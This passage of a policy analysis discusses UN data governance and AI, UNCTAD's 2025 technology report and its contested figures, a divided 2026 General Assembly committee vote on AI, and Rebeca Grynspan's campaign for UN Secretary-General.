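The gap between "technical" and "legal" fits the idea that contributors find technical interoperability easier to discuss. "Sovereignty" is not on any of the four lists, although the students treat it as a main point of conflict.

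These word lists are weak evidence. They give ranks without counts, so seventh and twentieth place could be close together or far apart. "Track" and "response" are among the top words on data flows, which suggests that wording from the questionnaires got into the analysis. On benefits, "meteorological" made the top ten while "benefits" did not make the top twenty, which seems to reflect a few long submissions more than a widely shared interest. A word count also doesn't show whether a contributor wants data localisation or wants to ban it.

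### Where AI comes in

The group's mandate covers data, not AI, but the Zero Draft calls for "coordinated governance approaches across both spheres", on the grounds that AI systems depend on the quality, provenance, transparency and accountability of data. Provenance is the record of where data came from, on what terms, and what people have done to them since.

An undated brief for the group by Melamed's organisation, the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, quotes that sentence and goes through the four topics to show where AI raises distinct problems. Its main distinction is between training data, which developers use to build a model, and inference data, such as the questions and documents people give the finished model. Developers can delete inference data after use, but information from training data can remain in a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour,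 and can be difficult or impossible to remove.

Suppose a health ministry sends 200,000 chest X-rays, with diagnoses but without names, to a company abroad that wants to train a model to detect tuberculosis. The ministry later discovers that 3,000 of the patients had agreed to treatment but not to research. If it kept good provenance records, it can identify their images and tell the company to delete them. The company can delete the images in minutes, but the model has already learned from them. To be sure of removing their influence, the company might have to retrain the model, and any later versions built on it, without those images. Leaving out the names doesn't settle the privacy question either, since models have been able to re-identify people from such data.

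A year later, a clinic in the same country sends the company one new X-ray to read. A contract can require the company to return the result and erase the image. A rule strict enough for the first transfer of 200,000 images could stop the clinic from using the tool at all, but those images need more protection than a rule designed for the clinic would give. If the company keeps the clinic's X-ray to improve its model, the X-ray becomes training data and needs the stricter treatment.

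A system in Malawi already separates data in much this way. People report emergencies by telephone, and locally trained speech recognition models transcribe the calls. According to ODET, the operators store the voice recordings used for training separately from the emergency reports, and typically delete the reports after use.

The ministry could also keep the X-rays on its own servers and let the company train the model there, a method called federated learning. That avoids the bulk transfer but requires computing power, and Africa has well under one per cent of the world's data centre capacity. Software can help governments control the original records. The South Centre notes that more than 75 developing countries use DHIS2, an open-source health data system that lets governments own their data and infrastructure. But owning the system does not let a government retrieve copies already used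 to train someone else's model.

Payment is harder still, because if the company sells its tuberculosis test to twenty countries, nobody can say with confidence how much of the income comes from one ministry's images. ODET calls this an unresolved traceability problem and suggests that the commission look at setting terms when people first get access to data. The ministry would then agree a price, or free use of the finished test, before sending anything. One South African speech dataset is free for African researchers, while other users pay a fee that funds the creation of more local data. The South Centre also pointed to the $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and American authors over the use of their books to train AI, and said that rights holders in developing countries cannot easily obtain anything similar.

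The Partnership would extend benefit-sharing to people who label data, such as those who mark suspicious areas on X-rays to train a model to find them. Many live in developing countries and work on short contracts, for low and irregular pay, under close electronic monitoring. Content moderators can also spend long periods viewing distressing material. The Partnership proposed minimum standards for such work and a duty to disclose labour practices. The proposal is sensible, but much of it is labour law, and members who want a narrow mandate have good grounds to say it belongs elsewhere.

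The Partnership's best argument for international rules is that developers might move training to wherever data protection is weakest, though it gave no examples. It also warned that uniform rules on data flows could deepen inequality, and wanted international cooperation on technical standards to leave countries free to regulate. These concerns are hard to reconcile, because a common minimum that stops developers from seeking out weak laws must also limit countries' freedom to set weaker rules.

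### A divided vote on AI

In late November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions and includes every member state, approved a Russian draft resolution affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 79 votes in favour, 57 against and 47 abstentions, with objections from the United States and the European Union. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42 abstentions. EconoTimes dates the vote to 25 November, but Kommersant published its report while it was still the 24th in New York.

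Much of the draft looks uncontroversial. RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) reports that it supports the scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue, both of which governments had already agreed to in the Compact. It also calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. The co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, and the Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov presented the result as a victory over the "diktat" of certain countries and corporations. Some of the 57 who voted against the draft probably objected to its sponsor or to a larger UN role more than to the text, so the vote is better evidence of distrust than of disagreement about what AI rules should contain.

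The 79 states were fewer than half of those that took part, but they were enough to send the draft to the full Assembly, which is due to vote on it in December. Burkina Faso and the United States both have seats in the working group, where either could block a recommendation alone.

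## Grynspan on AI governance, from the 2025 technology report to the race for UN Secretary-General

The working group approached AI through data. In early April 2025, a month before the group first met, UNCTAD's staff had already addressed AI directly in the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025). The report extended the 2021 argument about data to AI as a whole: a few companies in a few countries control what is needed to build AI, while most governments have little part in writing the rules. Grynspan signed the foreword.

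### Where the headline figures come from

*AI's $4.8 trillion future* (2025), UNCTAD's press release for the report, forecasts that the AI market will grow from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion in 2033. UNCTAD took the forecast from one market research firm, Facts and Factors, and applied that firm's annual growth rate to its own ten-year period. The implied rate is about 38 per cent a year. At 30 per cent, the market would reach $2.6 trillion, so changing one company's assumption lowers the total by almost half.

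The press release compares $4.8 trillion, a forecast of sales revenue, with the size of the German economy. But gross domestic product counts only the value added at each stage of production, while revenue can include the same chip more than once, when its maker sells it and again when a cloud company rents it out. The forecast also does not cover how the gains will be distributed, which is UNCTAD's concern.

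The claim that 100 firms account for 40 per cent of corporate research spending covers all industries, including pharmaceuticals and carmaking, not just AI. It comes from a European Commission scoreboard of the biggest research spenders, with figures for 2022. Software and computer services, where most AI development happens, made up about a quarter of the top 100's spending.

The 2,500 companies on the scoreboard spent €1.25 trillion on research, more than 80 per cent of the world's business-funded total. Spending was concentrated in the top 100, though UNCTAD's figures for their share appear to differ. In one passage it seems to mean that they spent 40 per cent of the €1.25 trillion, which would be closer to a third of the world total. Elsewhere it puts their share of the world total at over 40 per cent. American companies did about half of the top 100's spending and Chinese companies 13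 per cent, up from 2 per cent ten years earlier. No other developing country has a company among the 100.

The third figure is the 118 countries, mostly developing ones, that the press release describes as "absent from major AI governance discussions". The report's own claim is narrower. UNCTAD took the count from a UN advisory body of AI experts, which checked which countries were party to seven initiatives:

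- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–24)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the G7 leaders' statement on the Hiroshima AI process (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial statement (2024)

None of these is a UN initiative, and governments can't join the G7 or the G20 at will. The count leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, two 2024 General Assembly resolutions on AI, and the Compact, all open to nearly every country. The figure is good evidence that the smaller groups exclude most countries, but not that 118 countries have no voice on AI anywhere.

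### Grynspan's own words

Grynspan's foreword includes none of the three figures. She wrote that a few companies and countries dominate AI development, and that technological progress brings growth but does not by itself ensure a fair distribution of income. She called for international cooperation so that countries could "co-create a global artificial intelligence framework" and produce public goods (UNCTAD). The press release quotes the same sentence. She did not say who would negotiate the framework, whether it would be binding or which institution would host it. She had been more specific about data in 2022, when she suggested a new coordinating mechanism.

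On 7 April 2025 she opened the commission's 28th session. In her speech, which appears in UNCTAD's *Comisión de Ciencia y Tecnología para el Desarrollo, 28º período de sesiones*, she claimed that more people read the new report in its first 24 hours than had ever read UNCTAD's previous flagship. She said the AI divide rests on a data divide, which rests on a digital divide, which rests on gaps in electricity and infrastructure. She also said that technology "is not destiny – it is a choice".

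She also told delegates that the Compact had tasked the commission "to develop fundamental principles for data governance". That overstates paragraph 48, which makes such principles optional, but it matches the terms of reference the secretariat had drafted in March.

UNCTAD held its 16th ministerial conference that October, with two roundtables on AI and the digital economy. Grynspan said there that "AI's trajectory isn't predetermined" and that the outcome depends on choices about investment, governance and "whose voices shape the rules" (eTrade for all). This is her clearest case for wider participation, though she put investment first. The member states adopted their own text, the Geneva Consensus, urging stronger cooperation on science and technology and practical help for developing countries to build their skills.

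### What UNCTAD wants countries to share

The detailed proposals are in the report, not in Grynspan's foreword or speeches. UNCTAD's staff organised them around infrastructure, data and skills.

UNCTAD proposed a shared computing facility modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory where researchers from around the world share particle accelerators. A university team in Ghana could apply for computing time to train a crop disease model, much as physicists apply for time on an accelerator. The machines could be in several countries, connected by fast networks.

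UNCTAD gave no budget for the facility and no rule for dividing computing time. The budget matters because the cost of training the most advanced models has multiplied by 2.4 each year since 2016. If that continued, a facility that could afford to train one such model in its first year would need about eighty times as much to train one five years later. UNCTAD expects most small firms in developing countries to adapt existing models instead of building new ones, and a shared facility is much more plausible for that purpose.

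On data, it proposed linking scattered collections of open datasets and open-source software through common standards, with trusted hubs to check quality and security. For skills, it suggested an AI centre modelled on the UN's Climate Technology Centre and Network, which gives developing countries technical help and access to experts. It also advised governments to negotiate with cloud companies in regional groups, since a small country has little bargaining power alone.

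UNCTAD proposed that companies publish reports on their AI systems, similar to the environmental and social reports that many stock exchanges already require. Developers would assess how their systems affect jobs, the environment, human rights and safety, before and after release. Reporting would be voluntary at first and become mandatory once standards were ready, with fines or limits on deployment for companies that didn't comply. Fines would require a regulator, but UNCTAD proposed the science commission and similar forums only as places to discuss common requirements.

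### Little on loss of control

In the foreword and both sets of remarks, Grynspan focuses on who gains from AI and who has a say in it. She does not mention loss of control, the possibility that people could no longer correct or shut down an AI system. This is unsurprising for the head of a trade and development body, and these three short texts are only part of what she has said about AI.

Her staff went slightly further, writing that AI "could evolve into an active agent", and that as it grows faster and more powerful there may be less time to respond and less room for error. They cited the International AI Safety Report, a 2025 survey of research on the risks of advanced AI. In another chapter, UNCTAD says that a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and presents this as a scalable way for humans to control complex systems. This is too confident, because the 2023 study it cites, by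 Collin Burns and colleagues, was an early experiment in which the stronger models recovered only part of their full ability under weak supervision.

The proposal that bears most directly on dangerous systems is a licensing regime covering every stage from buying hardware to deploying a model. In a box on types of regulation, UNCTAD calls it "a possible solution" to the vagueness of voluntary principles, but does not include it among its main recommendations.

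The omission is awkward given the 118 figure. Two of the seven initiatives in that count, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul statement, are largely about the risks of the most advanced AI. If developing countries gained the seats UNCTAD wants for them, they would have to take positions on those risks, about which UNCTAD has told them very little.

### Would wider participation spread the benefits?

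One objection is that countries get rich from AI by having chips, capital and skilled people, and a place in a negotiation provides none of these. UNCTAD's own evidence can be used to support this objection.

| Input | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 supercomputers, 2024 | About a third of the machines, over half of total performance | 80 machines, under a tenth of US performance | Brazil, India and Russia are the other exceptions UNCTAD names among developing countries |
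| Private AI investment, 2023 | $67 billion | $7.8 billion | India: $1.4 billion |
| Origin of top-tier AI researchers | 18% | About half | Europe: 12% |

The figures on researchers are the least helpful because they show where people come from, not where they work. UNCTAD notes elsewhere that skilled workers typically move from developing to developed countries, so a country can produce talent without keeping it. UNCTAD also says Nvidia has 90 per cent of the market for the graphics processors used in large-scale computing, but the report it cites covers shipments of graphics boards for PCs, which is a different market.

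India is a reasonable test of the claim that participation brings benefits. It belongs to the G20, so it is not among the 118 countries, but its private AI investment in 2023 was about 2 per cent of the American figure. Membership clearly did not bring in much capital, though India might have received even less as an outsider, and one country can't settle the matter.

Countries can also benefit from AI without helping to write international rules. UNCTAD's case studies include portable X-ray machines with AI-assisted diagnosis and a tool that helps farmers control pests. These depend on local infrastructure, data and training. But most research on productivity gains from AI covers early adopters in rich countries, and UNCTAD cautions that it is not yet known whether latecomers will see similar gains.

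UNCTAD replies that countries need both participation and resources, and most of its international recommendations are about computing, open technology and skills. It gives two main reasons for participation. First, large countries can try to regulate the big AI companies, but small ones may lack the staff and economic weight to do so, and without common principles they have to accept decisions made elsewhere. Second, governments that draft rules without developing countries may overlook problems found mainly there, such as environmental damage from mining minerals for AI hardware, or poor conditions for content moderators. A later UNCTAD policy brief, from June 2025, similarly pairs disclosure rules with shared infrastructure and training (UNCTAD).

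The third reason, which is probably the best one though UNCTAD mentions it only briefly, is that data and intellectual property policies in developed countries can hold back innovation in developing ones. If a Kenyan company needs foreign medical images to train a model, the terms of access can matter as much as the price of computing. A country with a say in those terms might get better ones.

The argument is much weaker for chips and capital. Someone has to pay for a shared computing facility, and the governments and companies with the most hardware can refuse, however many countries ask. Taking part in the working group is also expensive, which may be one reason so many African members missed its September 2025 meeting. Wider participation could improve the rules on data and working conditions, but it would spread computing power only if the countries that already have it agreed to share.

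### Leave from UNCTAD and the race to succeed Guterres

Costa Rica nominated Grynspan to succeed António Guterres as UN Secretary-General, and her last working day at UNCTAD before the campaign was 27 February 2026. Guterres designated her Spanish deputy, Pedro Manuel Moreno, as acting head of UNCTAD from 1 April to 30 September while she was on special leave, according to UNCTAD's *Mr. Pedro Manuel Moreno*. Statements by UNCTAD's head during those six months are therefore Moreno's.

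They very probably include the speech in UNCTAD's *Commission on Science and Technology for Development, 29th session*, which does not name its speaker. The session was due in late April. The speaker repeated the $4.8 trillion forecast, this time comparing it with Japan's economy, and said that countries still fighting hunger and malaria could not afford the investment needed to train advanced AI. He also said that UN bodies had called on the commission "to lead on data governance". This goes beyond paragraph 48, as Grynspan had the year before. UNCTAD evidently kept the same position on AI and the commission's mandate in her absence.

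It is unclear who has run UNCTAD since 1 October. Grynspan spoke at the opening of its World Investment Forum in Doha on 25 October, and a photo caption in Al-Monitor's *Grynspan leads latest straw poll for UN chief* (2026) describes her as UNCTAD's secretary-general. On 3 December, the menu on the web page for UNCTAD's *Global Trade Update (December 2026)* (2026) also listed her as Secretary-General, but it listed Moreno as "Deputy and Acting Secretary-General". She has evidently kept the title, but Moreno may still be running UNCTAD.

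The Security Council recommends a candidate to the General Assembly, which makes the appointment. A recommendation needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. Members first test support in secret straw polls, marking each candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". Grynspan reportedly came first of seven candidates in the first poll, on 30 July (Massoud, 2026, *UN Security Council holds first secret straw poll*). After the ninth poll, on 20 November, Goldberg still called her the clear frontrunner but thought the race was wide open (Goldberg, 2026, *A New Twist in the Race for UN Secretary-General*).

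In the tenth poll, on 30 November, Grynspan received 11 votes to encourage and 4 to discourage, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates and Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett of Guyana followed with 8 encouraging votes each. Grynspan had more than enough support to pass, but two of the votes against her came from permanent members, and either could block her in a formal vote. Al-Monitor reported only one such vote against Nusseibeh. The ballots distinguish permanent from elected members but do not name countries, so the results can't show whether Grynspan's views on data or AI lost her any support.
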